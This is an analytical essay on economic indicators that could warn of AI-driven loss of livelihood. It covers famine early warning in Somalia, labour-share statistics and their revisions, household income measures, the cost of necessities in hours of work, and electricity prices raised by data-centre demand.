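In Somalia in 2011, relief came too late to change the outcome much, so the early forecasts can be checked against what happened. The UN's Food Security and Nutrition Analysis Unit (FSNAU) and the US government-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) monitored the country.

*2011 famine in South Somalia*, by Nur, Busili and colleagues, lists the warnings that came before the famine. In August 2010, after a good harvest, FSNAU cautioned that poor rains could soon reverse the gains. FEWS NET expected La Niña, a cooling of the Pacific that often brings drought to East Africa, to damage the harvest due in February. In November, FEWS NET suggested helping farmers and herders before the drought took hold. FSNAU reported crop failure and a severe water shortage in January 2011, and by March the forecasters were warning specifically of famine. The United Nations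 declared famine on 20 July. Nur and colleagues worked for FSNAU, so they were judging their own warnings, but Bailey's *Famine Early Warning and Early Action* (2012) also concluded that the famine should not have come as a surprise.

A warning's lead time depends on which harm it is measured against. Checchi and Robinson (2013), in *Mortality among populations of southern and central Somalia*, estimated that deaths rose above their expected level from October 2010, and that excess deaths exceeded 20,000 a month from May to October 2011. The first warnings came eleven months before the famine declaration and nine months before the worst period, but only two months before the first excess deaths. The declaration came more than two months into the worst period.

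Wage-to-grain ratios, like the one Sen calculated for Bolpur, and livestock-to-grain ratios were among the main evidence of lost access to food. In a drought, a goat can buy less grain both because herders are selling thin animals in a crowded market and because grain prices rise. By August 2011, a day's wage in the mixed farming and herding area of Bay bought 82 per cent less sorghum than in the baseline year. In a similar area of Bakool, a day's wage bought 57 per cent less and a goat bought 76 per cent less. Along the river in Lower Shabelle, a day's wage bought 46 per cent less maize.

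The smallest of these falls in wages was in the region with the most deaths. Checchi and Robinson estimated that the emergency killed 9 per cent of the population of Lower Shabelle, compared with 6.4 per cent in Bay and 2.9 per cent in Bakool. Poor families on the river had relied on their own crops for 75 per cent of their minimum food and on wages for only 10 per cent, and their harvest had fallen by 64 per cent. Conflict, disease and access to aid also differed between regions. A ratio gives good warning only for people who get their food through the exchange it measures. It should work better for most city dwellers, who buy nearly everything with wages, than it did for the families on the river.

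Checchi and Robinson used the same ratio, the amount of cereal a day's wage would buy, to help estimate the deaths. Their statistical model, built from 205 surveys, combined the ratio with livelihood, conflict, epidemics and aid to fill in death rates where nobody had carried out a survey. They estimated that 258,000 people died, about half of them children under five. That figure assumes that deaths would have stayed near their usual level if wages had kept their value in grain, so it cannot independently prove the link between the ratio and deaths. Other assumptions gave totals as low as 143,000. The study appeared in May 2013, fifteen months after the famine had officially ended.

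The warnings failed to bring help for reasons that better data would not have fixed. Militias had forced international agencies out of parts of the south in 2009, and US anti-terrorism law obstructed aid to areas that armed groups controlled. FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012) attributes the failure to a lack of incentives for early action. Donors may look wasteful if they pay for a disaster that never happens, which gives them a reason to wait for proof that people need the money. Substantial aid arrived only after the declaration, an indicator that required people to be dying already.

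### When the indicators disappear

The US government created FEWS NET in 1985, after a famine in Ethiopia, to forecast hunger 6 to 12 months ahead. During a freeze on foreign aid, the contractor that runs it received an order to stop work on 27 January 2025, and the FEWS NET website went offline two days later, as Eco-Business reported in *Global hunger monitor faces 'large gap' after US aid cuts*. FEWS NET resumed work in late June.

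FEWS NET's independence from the countries it monitored had been a particular strength. The radio station WYSU (2025) reported that Sudan's government stopped cooperating with the UN-led system in 2024, but FEWS NET did not need local governments to produce its reports. It was not independent of the US government, however, and in 2026 the State Department ordered it to stop publishing on Somalia, Yemen and Afghanistan, three countries to which the United States had cut aid. Jeremy Konyndyk, a former senior US aid official, told NPR in *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026) that he thought the government did not want a record of the damage. His explanation is plausible but unproven. The department attributed such changes to need, policy priorities, access and cost, and it lifted the suspension in September.

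By late November 2026 FEWS NET was again close to stopping. Reuters' *US famine monitor to halt reporting as funding shortfall hits staff* (2026) describes an email telling aid officials that the monitor would not publish its December update because the State Department had not confirmed funding for the fiscal year that began in October. More than half its field workers were due to lose their jobs by the end of the year. The department denied any plan to close it and said funding for its reports ran until April 2027.

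The IPC still operates, but aid agencies cannot simply substitute one system for the other. The two use compatible five-phase scales but differ in methods, coverage and publication dates. HeiGIT, a German geoinformation institute that compared them for Somalia, warns that switching may change when early action is taken. Farming Portal's *Global food security monitoring goes dark* also reports that the 2026 *Global Report on Food Crises* found no usable figures for 18 of the 65 countries and territories it selected, its lowest coverage in a decade. A global total can therefore fall because a hungry country has dropped out of it, so analysts should treat a missing figure as unknown, not zero.

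The United States has also lost its main measure of domestic hunger. On 20 September 2025, USDA (2025) announced the end of its household food security reports, calling them "redundant, costly, politicized, and extraneous". It argued that food insecurity had barely changed while spending on food stamps rose by 87 per cent between 2019 and 2023. The last report, published that December, found that 13.7 per cent of households were food insecure in 2024, the highest figure in about a decade, though not a statistically significant change from 13.5 per cent the year before.

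The department points out that other surveys still collect data on hunger. Michele Ver Ploeg, who used to lead its research on food assistance, told Douglas that none of them is really comparable, and the gap is widest for children. The loss also makes an effect of AI harder to detect, because 30 years of nearly identical questions gave researchers a baseline from before the technology spread. A new survey in 2027 could not recover data for the missing years.

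The reports had not resumed by late September 2026, when Bread for the World's *The Case for Restoring Household Food Security Data* (2026) called on Congress to restore them. Democrats have introduced bills to do so. Maine has passed a law requiring its own annual survey and expects to publish a first report by early 2027, but it will have no current national average for comparison.

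## Labour's share of income

The labour share, the part of an economy's income that goes to workers as pay, makes up most of $s$ in the coverage ratio. *Productivity and Costs* (2026), a quarterly release from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), put the US labour share at 52.8 per cent for the second quarter of 2026, during an AI boom. That was the lowest figure in a series that begins in 1947.

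### How the BLS computes it

The BLS calculates labour's share by dividing what businesses pay for work, including wages, salaries, benefits and the employer's payroll taxes, by the value of what they produce. The measure leaves out farms, government, non-profit institutions and households, so it covers about 76 per cent of GDP. It would not change if a tax office or a charity hospital replaced its clerks with software.

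The same ratio can be written per hour of work:

$$\text{labour share} = \frac{\text{pay per hour}}{\text{output per hour} \times \text{price of output}}$$

The share therefore falls whenever pay grows more slowly than productivity and prices combined. The BLS publishes all three for the business sector, which is the nonfarm sector plus farms:

| Second quarter of 2026 | Pay per hour | Output per hour | Price of output | Implied change in labour share |
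|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the previous quarter, annual rate | +2.4% | +1.2% | +7.4% | about −6% |
| From a year earlier | +3.5% | +2.1% | +4.7% | about −3% |

AI that lets companies produce more with fewer people should raise output per hour. But in the quarter when labour's share of income reached a record low, most of the fall came from prices rising faster than pay. Even with no productivity growth, the share would have fallen at an annual rate of 4.7 per cent. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) describes oil-driven inflation that spring and summer. Productivity explains more of the fall over the whole year, but high oil prices can evidently produce a record low without any contribution from AI.

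### Revisions

The BLS publishes a first estimate about five weeks after a quarter ends and then corrects it as better data arrive.

| Quarter of 2026 | When published | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| First | First estimate | 54.1% |
| First | June | 53.7% |
| First | By October | 53.6% |
| Second | 6 August | 52.9% |
| Second | 3 September | 52.8% |
| Third | 5 November | 53.0% |

The BLS first estimated labour's share of US output in the first quarter at 54.1 per cent (Indeed Hiring Lab, 2026). It revised the figure to 53.7 per cent in June (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026) and later to 53.6 per cent (UA.News, *Labor's share of US output falls to record 52.8%*, 2026). The share fell to 52.8 per cent in the second quarter, a drop of 0.8 points from the latest first-quarter figure. Comparing it with the first estimate would wrongly give a drop of 1.3 points. This mistake is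 easy to make, since CBS News' *This number helps explain why many Americans are down on the economy* still gave 54.1 per cent on 30 June, almost four weeks after the BLS had replaced it.

The figures used to calculate labour's share are also revised both up and down. In June, the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimate of first-quarter productivity growth from an annual rate of 0.8 per cent to 0.3 per cent (Quartz, 2026). Two months later, it raised the estimate back to 0.8 per cent.

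The BLS has probably revised away the previous record low. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that labour's share fell to 53.0 per cent in the third quarter, the lowest in the series. That can be true only if the BLS has raised its second-quarter figure to at least 53.0 per cent. RTTNews' *U.S. Labor Productivity Surges More Than Expected In Q3* (2026) reports a revision that explains part of the increase. The BLS raised second-quarter growth in unit labour costs, the pay that goes into each unit of output, from 1.2 to 1.9 per cent. But that revision adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the share, so the BLS must also have changed its figures for prices or for earlier quarters.

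Revisions of half a point do not cast doubt on the long decline in labour's share. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports a share of 66.2 per cent at the end of 1960 and 63.9 per cent at the start of 2000. But revisions of that size matter to users of a warning system, who want to know whether something has changed recently.

### Problems of measurement

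A self-employed person's income is partly pay for her work and partly a return on her equipment and savings, and nobody can observe the split. The BLS assumes that she earns the same per hour as employees in her sector. Suppose a freelance translator works 1,500 hours a year and earns 60,000 in fees, and employees earn 40 an hour. The BLS credits her with 60,000 of labour income. If AI translation halves her fees and she works the same hours, the BLS still credits her with 60,000, while recorded output falls by 30,000. The labour share rises slightly even though she is poorer. The measure therefore misses this loss of income among freelancers, who have little protection against a fall in demand. *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin, 2013) attributed about a third of the decline in the published figure to the way statisticians impute self-employed people's labour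 income.

Official figures can understate labour's share by counting some high earners' pay as profit. Many partners in law firms and hedge funds take their earnings as business profits, which pass through to their personal tax returns. Elise Gould of the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning research group, points out that the Commerce Department counts this money as profit even when it is really pay, but she thinks this explains only part of the decline in labour's share. The economist M. Ray Perryman, writing in Texas Border Business' *Nonfarm Business Sector Records Lowest Labor Share in Economic History* (2026), says the practice has been fairly stable over time, in which case it can't explain the recent fall.

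Depreciation makes the shift of income from labour to capital look larger than it is. When a company replaces a worn-out server, the cost comes out of its gross income, and shareholders cannot spend that money. Perryman cites Tax Foundation estimates that depreciation takes nearly 17 cents of each dollar of gross income and taxes take about another 10. Computers wear out quickly, so an economy that uses more of them must spend a growing share of its output on replacing them. After depreciation and taxes, the share of net income going to profits, interest and rents still rose from about 17 per cent in 2000 to 22.6 per cent recently.

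The measured labour share depends on how statisticians treat software, research and other intangible capital. Suppose a company sells goods worth 100 and pays 60 in wages, including 10 to programmers who write software for the company's own use. If statisticians treat the software as a running cost, the labour share is 60 per cent. If they treat it as an investment, the company's output rises to 110 and the share falls to 54.5 per cent, although nobody's pay has changed. National accountants have switched from the first treatment to the second. Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng (2020), in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital*, concluded that this accounting change explains the whole long-run decline in the American labour share. Statisticians face the same choice with an AI laboratory's payroll, since its researchers build a model that may earn money for years.

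Still, the newer treatment is defensible, because the owners do receive the income that software earns later. There is also evidence beyond the labour share. Phillips quotes Michael Feroli of JPMorgan, who finds that non-financial companies have earned an unusually high rate of return on capital since the pandemic. Counting more spending as investment would not by itself change that rate much, because it raises both profits and the stock of capital.

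A broader measure of labour's share includes government and charities but doesn't impute any pay to the self-employed. *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that employees received 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income, the total of all incomes earned in the economy, in the third quarter of 2026. On current figures, 2026 will be the first year since 1929 in which employees receive less than half. The two measures differ by more than three percentage points, but both show a decline, which is good evidence that the decline doesn't result from the choice of sectors.

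### Evidence from other countries

If technology drives the decline in labour's share, the share should also be falling in other countries that use the same technology. Economists disagree about whether it is. In *Perspectives on the Labor Share* (2024), Loukas Karabarbounis documents declines across countries and industries, including in the United States, where by 2022 labour's share was the lowest since the Great Depression. In *Revisiting the Global Decline of the (Non-housing) Labor Share* (2020), Gutiérrez and Piton excluded housing and self-employment, which countries record differently, and found that the share had been roughly stable in most other advanced economies. If they are right, some causes of the American decline would be specific to the United States.

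Labour's share can move a long way for reasons unconnected with AI, as it has in Turkey. *Ücretin GSYH’deki payı Türkiye’de %34,5, dünyada %53* (Kıvanç, 2026), a Turkish newspaper report, puts the country's labour share at 40.2 per cent in 2016, 26.1 in 2022 and 36.9 in 2024. That swing is larger than the American decline since 2000. Official inflation in Turkey passed 80 per cent in 2022, and wages probably took time to catch up.

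South Korea is closely tied to the AI boom because it makes memory chips. The Korea Times' *Real household income falls despite chip export boom* (2026) reports that the country's economy grew by 3.4 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while average household income fell by 2.1 per cent after inflation. Earnings from work fell by 9.2 per cent in the poorest fifth of households and rose by 4.9 per cent in the richest. These figures measure household income, not labour's share of income, and the fall in real income was the first in ten quarters, so it may not last. Still, this is a clear case of AI-related output growing while poorer workers earned less.

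### How much of the fall is due to AI

Most of the American decline came too early for generative AI to have caused it. Labour's share fell from 63.9 per cent and has mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010, whereas ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Karabarbounis discusses changes in technology and in the markets for products, labour and capital as possible explanations. Other common explanations are imports from low-wage countries, weaker unions, lower taxes on capital and the growth of very profitable "superstar" firms. These causes overlap, and no study has divided the decline among them in a way that most economists accept.

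The fall in labour's share over the last few years is harder to explain. In a November speech reported by Asianet Newsable (2026), Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said that the decline had accelerated after the pandemic and had been especially steep over the previous year. He attributed some of it to measurement problems but saw a clear downward trend after adjusting for them. He also said that AI had so far displaced relatively few workers. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind the gap between profits and pay largely predate the AI boom. He credits older automation, cost-cutting and investment.

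AI could lower the labour share without displacing anyone, and a count of displaced workers would not capture this. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned about six times as much as Walmart last year with fewer than a tenth as many employees. If spending moves from companies like Walmart to companies like Alphabet, a smaller part of the total goes to pay, even if every shop assistant keeps her job. Technology companies now make about 30 per cent of the earnings of the S&P 500, compared with less than 20 per cent before the pandemic, and much of the increase comes from the construction of AI systems. Lower pay could have the same effect. Karabarbounis told the Wall Street Journal that computer science graduates may still find work, but in jobs that pay less than they had hoped for.

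### Young workers in exposed occupations

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, first published in August 2025, uses payroll records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI can perform, then compared workers of different ages within the same firms. Among 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, employment had fallen by 13 per cent since late 2022 relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations had no such fall. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them.

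Comparing jobs within the same firm helps rule out company-wide trouble as the cause, because a struggling company should cut jobs exposed to AI and unexposed jobs alike. The comparison deals less well with shocks that hit particular kinds of work. For example, technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic, interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and cutting junior programmers was an obvious way to save money.

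In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 1 per cent on either. Denmark has a different labour market, and the surveys ended in 2024, before companies made much use of AI agents that carry out long tasks alone. An average over workers who already have jobs could also conceal a decline in hiring. The two studies are therefore compatible if employers keep their present staff and hire fewer beginners. In November 2026, Barr similarly saw few displaced workers overall but signs of substitution among the young and inexperienced.

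Weak hiring by itself is poor evidence that AI is slowing job growth. American employers created 584,000 jobs in 2025, down from 2 million in 2024, but a shrinking workforce slows job growth even if AI has no effect. One estimate cited by UA.News is that the number of foreign-born workers has fallen by 1.1 to 1.4 million since January 2025.

The labour share can detect a broad displacement of workers, but it could hardly register an early one confined to beginners, when there would be more time to respond. Suppose that young workers in the most exposed occupations receive 1 per cent of all pay and lose 13 per cent of it while output stays the same. The labour share would fall by about 0.07 percentage points, less than the BLS's rounding. By contrast, two Goldman Sachs analysts think AI could displace 6 to 7 per cent of jobs during its adoption. If the displaced workers earned average pay,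 found no other work and left output unchanged, the share would fall by about 3.5 points.

### Wages that rise before they collapse

Anton Korinek's work with Stiglitz dealt with machines that replace all labour. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), which he wrote with Donghyun Suh, models the years before that point. It divides work into small tasks and ranks them by complexity, with more complex tasks needing more computing power. As computing gets cheaper, machines take over the simplest tasks first, then increasingly complex ones.

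Automation has two opposite effects on wages. Displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks, which pushes pay down. But machines also produce more of everything else, which makes the work only people can do more valuable and pushes pay up. Which effect is larger depends on whether investment keeps pace with automation. If enough tasks always remain too complex for machines, wages may rise forever. If human abilities have an upper limit and machines reach it, wages collapse to what it costs a machine to do the same work. Wages can start falling before that point if automation outpaces investment. In Korinek and Suh's simulations of full automation after about 5 years and after about 20, wages can rise for part of the transition before they fall.

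An invented path shows what this does to a warning. Pay per worker is the labour share multiplied by output per worker.

| Stage | Output per worker | Labour share | Pay per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| 2 | 150 | 50% | 75 |
| 3 | 250 | 38% | 95 |
| 4 | 400 | 15% | 60 |
| 5 | 600 | 4% | 24 |

If a worker's necessities cost 40 throughout, she can afford them until some time after stage 4. In this model her pay rises until stage 3, so someone watching only her pay would have just the short decline afterwards in which to react. The labour share starts falling two stages before pay does. However, its first three values would be the same in an economy where new human tasks kept appearing and pay never fell, so a falling labour share doesn't prove that workers are in danger.

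One could treat a fall in the share as a warning only once it outpaces growth in output per worker, since pay then starts to fall. The United States met that condition in the year to the second quarter of 2026, when the share fell by about 3 per cent and output per hour rose by 2.1 per cent. A quarter later, hourly pay was 1.0 per cent higher than a year earlier after adjusting for consumer prices. Inflation had triggered the warning, and the model's turning point would be hard to distinguish from such an episode while it was happening.

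The record since 2000 looks like the early stages of the table, with American workers earning more but receiving a smaller share of income. Output per hour has risen by 66 per cent, while hourly pay after inflation has risen by 25 per cent. The fall in labour's share would by itself have limited pay growth to about 38 per cent. Pay grew less than that partly because consumer prices rose faster than the price of what businesses produce.

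### An AI share of GDP

A fall in labour's share of income does not show whether AI is the cause, because other factors, such as oil, monopoly and low taxes, can also increase what owners receive. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose measuring an "AI share of GDP", separate from the shares of labour and other capital, but they do not specify what it should include.

A hypothetical translation agency earns 100 from its clients, pays its translators 60 and keeps 40. If it replaces half of them with an AI subscription that costs 5, its wage bill falls to 30 and its profit rises to 65. AI's share of this small economy is then 5 per cent by sales, 30 per cent by wages saved and 50 per cent by volume of translation. AI's measured share of GDP could even fall while AI took over most work, because competition among AI companies can lower prices. If the subscription fell to 1, AI's share by sales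 would fall to 1 per cent, although the software would still do half of the translating.

National accounts can't show how much income AI generates because they sort income by who legally receives it, and an AI system can't legally receive any. The income it generates appears as profit for the firm that uses it, the company that trained it, the owner of the data centre or the maker of the chips, mixed with profits from everything else those firms do. When a business buys AI as a service, its accounts record a running cost, like electricity. When it builds its own, they record an investment in software. The 2025 revision of the System of National Accounts, the international standard, recommends a separate line for AI within software. That will help, but it will measure what companies spend on building AI, not the income AI generates or the labour it replaces.

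Even very large spending on imported servers adds nothing to GDP, because the price of each server is counted as investment and then subtracted as an import. Roytburg reports that American net imports of large computers, mostly servers for AI, reached an annual rate of 450 billion dollars in the summer of 2026, up from about 50 billion a year through 2023.

Surveying firms about which tasks AI performs, and what they used to pay people to do them, would come closer to measuring the quantity Kulveit and colleagues care about, but it would be expensive and partly guesswork. A good measure of the AI share would help with attribution, the test on which the labour share does worst. It would be no better than the labour share at showing whether a person without a job can buy food.

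### The labour share as a warning

The labour share's main advantages are its speed and long history. A first estimate appears five weeks after the quarter ends, whereas a skipped meal could take 20 months to appear in the American hunger statistics. Revisions are rarely large enough to obscure a movement of more than a point. The labour share should also start falling well before wages do. Manipulation is a moderate worry. President Trump dismissed the head of the BLS in August 2025 after a weak jobs report, but a second agency, the Bureau of Economic Analysis, compiles much of the pay and output data, and a false figure would have to agree with company accounts and tax receipts.

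Labour's share of income has a very weak link to subsistence. Kıvanç lists labour shares of 27.5 per cent for Qatar and 29.6 per cent for Ireland, around half the American level, yet neither country has widespread hunger. Qatar's gas revenue funds generous state support, and multinational companies book large profits in Ireland that have little to do with Irish workers. How a fall in the share affects people depends on prices and on income from assets and transfers, which the share excludes.

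A warning based on labour's share of income would have been active for most of the past 25 years in the United States, but no general loss of food or shelter followed. Nobody has specified a value that should trigger action, and it is hard to see which value should. Daco doesn't regard 50 per cent as a floor. Jason Draho of UBS told the Wall Street Journal that a political backlash would begin if the share kept falling sharply, but this assumes that voters keep the influence Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose.

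If labour's share fell by more than a percentage point, and the fall remained after a year of revisions and was due to productivity rather than prices, it would justify a low-cost response. For example, a government could pay for faster surveys of income, rent and food in the occupations that AI affects most.

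## Household income measured against the price of necessities

To fill the gaps that the labour share leaves, statisticians need to know what each group of households receives from all sources and what its necessities cost.

### What reaches households

Household disposable income is what households receive from wages, their own businesses, interest, dividends, rent and benefits, minus the taxes they pay. Dividing it by national income gives the household income share. In the invented economy below, that share holds steady while the labour share falls.

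| Flow | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 45 |
| Property income that households receive | 15 | 22 |
| Profits that companies keep or pay in tax | 25 | 33 |
| National income | 100 | 100 |
| Benefits that households receive | 15 | 25 |
| Taxes that households pay | −18 | −20 |
| Household disposable income | 72 | 72 |

Wages fall by 15. Shareholders receive 7 more, and the government raises benefits by 10. It pays for the increase by collecting 8 more in company taxes and 2 more in household taxes. The household share stays at 72 per cent, but a dismissed worker who owns no shares and doesn't qualify for the benefits loses her whole income.

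Labour's share and disposable income's share of GDP are already far apart in the United States. In a February 2026 column for Reuters, Jamie McGeever put labour's share at 53.8 per cent, consumer spending at around 70 per cent of GDP and saving at 3.5 per cent of disposable income. The last two figures imply that disposable income is at least 72 per cent of GDP. Part of the gap exists because the labour share covers only nonfarm businesses, but benefits and property income also contribute.

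Some household income, such as public health insurance, cannot be spent on food. *The Distribution of Household Income, 2022* (Congressional Budget Office, 2026) reports that, for the poorest fifth of households, public health insurance for children and people on low incomes was worth 9 per cent of income before taxes and means-tested benefits in 1979 and 48 per cent in 2022. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation puts the group's average income at $26,200, so the insurance was worth about $12,600 per household. If hospitals raise their prices, the measured value of the insurance can rise without giving families any more money for rent. A measure of access to food and shelter should therefore leave out medical benefits, even though losing them would force many families to choose between treatment and groceries.

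### Income by group

The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Distribution of Personal Income* estimates that the poorest fifth of households received 5.2 per cent of national personal income in 2025 and the richest fifth received 52.7 per cent. If the poorest fifth lost a tenth of their income, the total would fall by only about half a per cent, and a 1 per cent rise for the richest fifth would offset that loss. Average income is therefore a very poor guide to how people near the minimum are faring.

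Median income, the income of the household in the middle, is less affected by very high incomes than the mean, but it doesn't show how the poor are doing. The Census Bureau's *Income, Poverty and Health Insurance Coverage in the United States* (2026) put median household income at $87,460 in 2025. *Household income hits record, but lower earners lose ground* (Contreras, 2026) reported that this was a record, 2.6 per cent above the previous year after inflation. A household at the 10th percentile, where only a tenth of households have less income, had about $20,010, not significantly different from the year before.

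The Bureau of Economic Analysis figures also show the poorest households falling behind. Equitable Growth (2026), an American research organisation that studies inequality, reports that the poorest fifth's income grew by 1.5 per cent after inflation in 2025, compared with 2.7 per cent for the middle three-fifths. The calculation apparently applies one inflation rate to everybody, because adjusting for inflation lowers growth by about 2.6 percentage points for both the poorest and the richest fifth. If prices rose faster than average for poor families, the 1.5 per cent figure overstates their income growth.

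The poorest fifth's share of household income depends heavily on how it is measured. It was 3 per cent in the Census figures for 2025, 4 per cent of income before means-tested benefits in the Congressional Budget Office's figures for 2022, and 5.2 per cent in the Bureau of Economic Analysis estimate, which adjusts for household size. In *Reconciling the Official Poverty Measure and CBO's Distributional Analysis of Household Income*, the budget office tries to explain why the poorest fifth's income rose significantly by its own measure between 1979 and 2021, while official poverty did not fall significantly. The official measure excludes food stamps, medical benefits and tax credits, all of which grew. An effect of AI would therefore be easier to detect by following one series over time, because switching between series could change the figure more than AI would in a year.

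The Supplemental Poverty Measure is the official American statistic closest to the share of people with a coverage ratio below 1. It adds benefits to a family's income, subtracts taxes, work expenses and medical expenses, and compares the result with a threshold based on the cost of food, clothing, housing and utilities. By this measure 13.1 per cent of Americans were poor in 2025, statistically unchanged from 2024, although median income had reached a record. Medical expenses put 7.7 million of them below the threshold. The threshold reflects what ordinary American families spend, so most people just below it are not close to starvation.

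AI may not harm the poorest fifth of households first. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr points out in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (2026) that better-paid workers are much more exposed to generative AI. A programmer who loses her job might fall from the second-richest fifth into the poorest, where her remaining income could raise the group's average. Because the people in each fifth change from year to year, statisticians also need surveys or tax records that follow the same households over time.

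### Consumption's share of GDP

Kulveit and colleagues worry that supply chains will stop serving people once household purchases become a small part of the economy. Household consumption as a share of GDP measures this. It equals household disposable income as a share of GDP multiplied by the fraction of that income households spend.

Consumption can therefore hold up for a while after income weakens. If disposable income fell from 75 to 72 per cent of GDP and households spent 96 per cent of it instead of 92, consumption would stay at about 69 per cent of GDP. McGeever described something similar in early 2026, when Americans were drawing on savings and rising asset prices supported spending by wealthy households, even as companies hired fewer people.

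Higher spending by the rich can also hide cuts by everyone else. If the richest fifth account for half of all consumer spending and increase their share of it by 10 per cent, the other four-fifths can cut theirs by 10 per cent without changing the total. Producers would still have reason to serve human customers, but more would sell holidays and kitchens and fewer would sell cheap food. The Bureau of Economic Analysis is developing estimates of spending by income group that could reveal this shift, but the current ones stop at 2023.

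A fall in household consumption as a share of GDP doesn't prove that people lack necessities. In China, household consumption fell to little more than a third of GDP during the 2000s while extreme poverty declined steeply, because the economy was growing so fast. A boom in data centre construction could similarly lower consumption's share by adding to GDP, without anyone buying less. The quantities of food and electricity that the poorest households buy would be much better evidence of deprivation.

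### Hours of work for a basket of necessities

Sen's Bolpur ratio measured how much rice a day's wage could buy. The same idea works for several necessities at once if it is turned upside down, to give the hours of work that a fixed basket costs:

$$H = \frac{\sum_i p_i q_i}{w}$$

Here $q_i$ is the quantity of each item in the basket, $p_i$ is its price and $w$ is a low hourly wage after tax.

The simplest version of this measure uses the price of everything consumers buy. Scripps News' *Americans are getting poorer despite bigger paychecks* (2026) reports official figures that wages and salaries rose 3.1 per cent in the year to September 2026, while consumer prices rose 3.7 per cent. The federal minimum wage has been $7.25 an hour since 2009, so for workers who earn it, $H$ rises as fast as prices.

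| Hours of work for the same basket | September 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Worker whose pay rose with the average | 100 | 100.6 |
| Worker on the federal minimum wage | 100 | 103.7 |

By contrast, hourly pay in the productivity release rose faster than prices over the same year. But that figure includes benefits and averages the pay of people who are working, so it can rise because low-paid people have lost their jobs. A warning system that used it could therefore register those job losses as an improvement.

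The table covers all consumer prices, but the price of necessities can move very differently. In the next example, also invented, a worker's pay rises by 3 per cent while the price of the necessities she buys rises by 10 per cent.

| Monthly cost | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | 900 | 990 |
| Food | 300 | 315 |
| Energy | 120 | 150 |
| Water | 30 | 33 |
| Whole basket | 1,350 | 1,488 |
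| Hourly wage after tax | 15.00 | 15.45 |
| Hours of work needed | 90.0 | 96.3 |

A general price index could miss a fall in workers' ability to afford necessities. If a worker's wage rises by 3 per cent while the price of a basket of necessities rises by 10 per cent, she has to work about 7 per cent longer to buy the basket. But if necessities make up 40 per cent of consumer spending and AI cuts the price of everything else by 7 per cent, the index barely changes, and official statistics would show her real wage rising by about 3 per cent. The index is misleading for her because its weights come from total spending, so households that spend more count for more.

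The Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes price indexes for different income groups, which partly address this problem. But those indexes still include everything each group buys, so falling entertainment prices could offset rising rent. A fixed basket ignores a family's ability to switch from beef to lentils, so it overstates the burden of rising food prices. It is fairly accurate for water and rent, which have few substitutes.

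$H$ also doesn't show whether the worker can get enough hours. If her employer cuts her hours to 90 a month in the second year, her wages cover only 93 per cent of the basket. Dividing the hours she works by $H$ gives the part of her coverage ratio that comes from wages. A value below 1 is a clear danger sign, because her wages no longer cover the basket.

### Data centres and electricity bills

PJM Interconnection runs the power grid for 67 million people in 13 American states and Washington, DC. In its capacity auctions, it pays power stations to be available when demand is highest. Utilities pass much of this cost on to their customers. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) gives the prices, in dollars per megawatt of capacity per day:

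| Year of delivery | Auction price |
|---|---|
| 2024/25 | 28.92 |
| 2025/26 | 269.92 |
| 2026/27 | 329.17 |
| 2027/28 | 333.44 |
| 2028/29 | 325.00 |

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, attributes much of the increase to data centres. Its president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive that they accounted for $29.4 billion, or 46 per cent, of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions. In the July 2026 auction, they accounted for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion. The company recalculates each auction without data centre demand and treats the difference as the data centres' effect.

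Much of that demand doesn't exist yet. In the auction for 2027/28, forecasts of unbuilt data centres raised prices by 61 per cent, while existing and committed ones raised them by only 4 per cent, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026). Households may therefore be paying for capacity to serve data centres that will never be built.

The attribution seems broadly sound for the next few years, because companies cannot build new power stations quickly. Over a longer period, the lack of new supply needs its own explanation. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* blames uncertainty about future demand and auction reforms, which discourages investors. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* also mentions global supply chain problems. Restricting data centres would address only part of the increase.

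The effect on household budgets is noticeable but still fairly small. If residents paid the whole $6.3 billion, each would pay about $94 a year. A two-person household living on $20,010 would spend just under 1 per cent of its income on this. Businesses and data centres pay some of the total, and PJM (2026) notes that utilities with their own power stations or private contracts avoid the auction price. But the $6.3 billion omits the higher energy and transmission costs that Bowring also attributes to data centres.

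Across the United States, however, retail electricity prices generally rose less between 2019 and 2024 in the states where demand grew fastest, according to a 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle. Much of a bill pays for wires and other fixed costs, so a large new customer can lower everyone else's bills if the grid has spare capacity. The study period ended before the first very high auction price reached PJM's customers in June 2025. New demand probably lowers bills where there is spare capacity and raises them where supply is short, as it now is in PJM.

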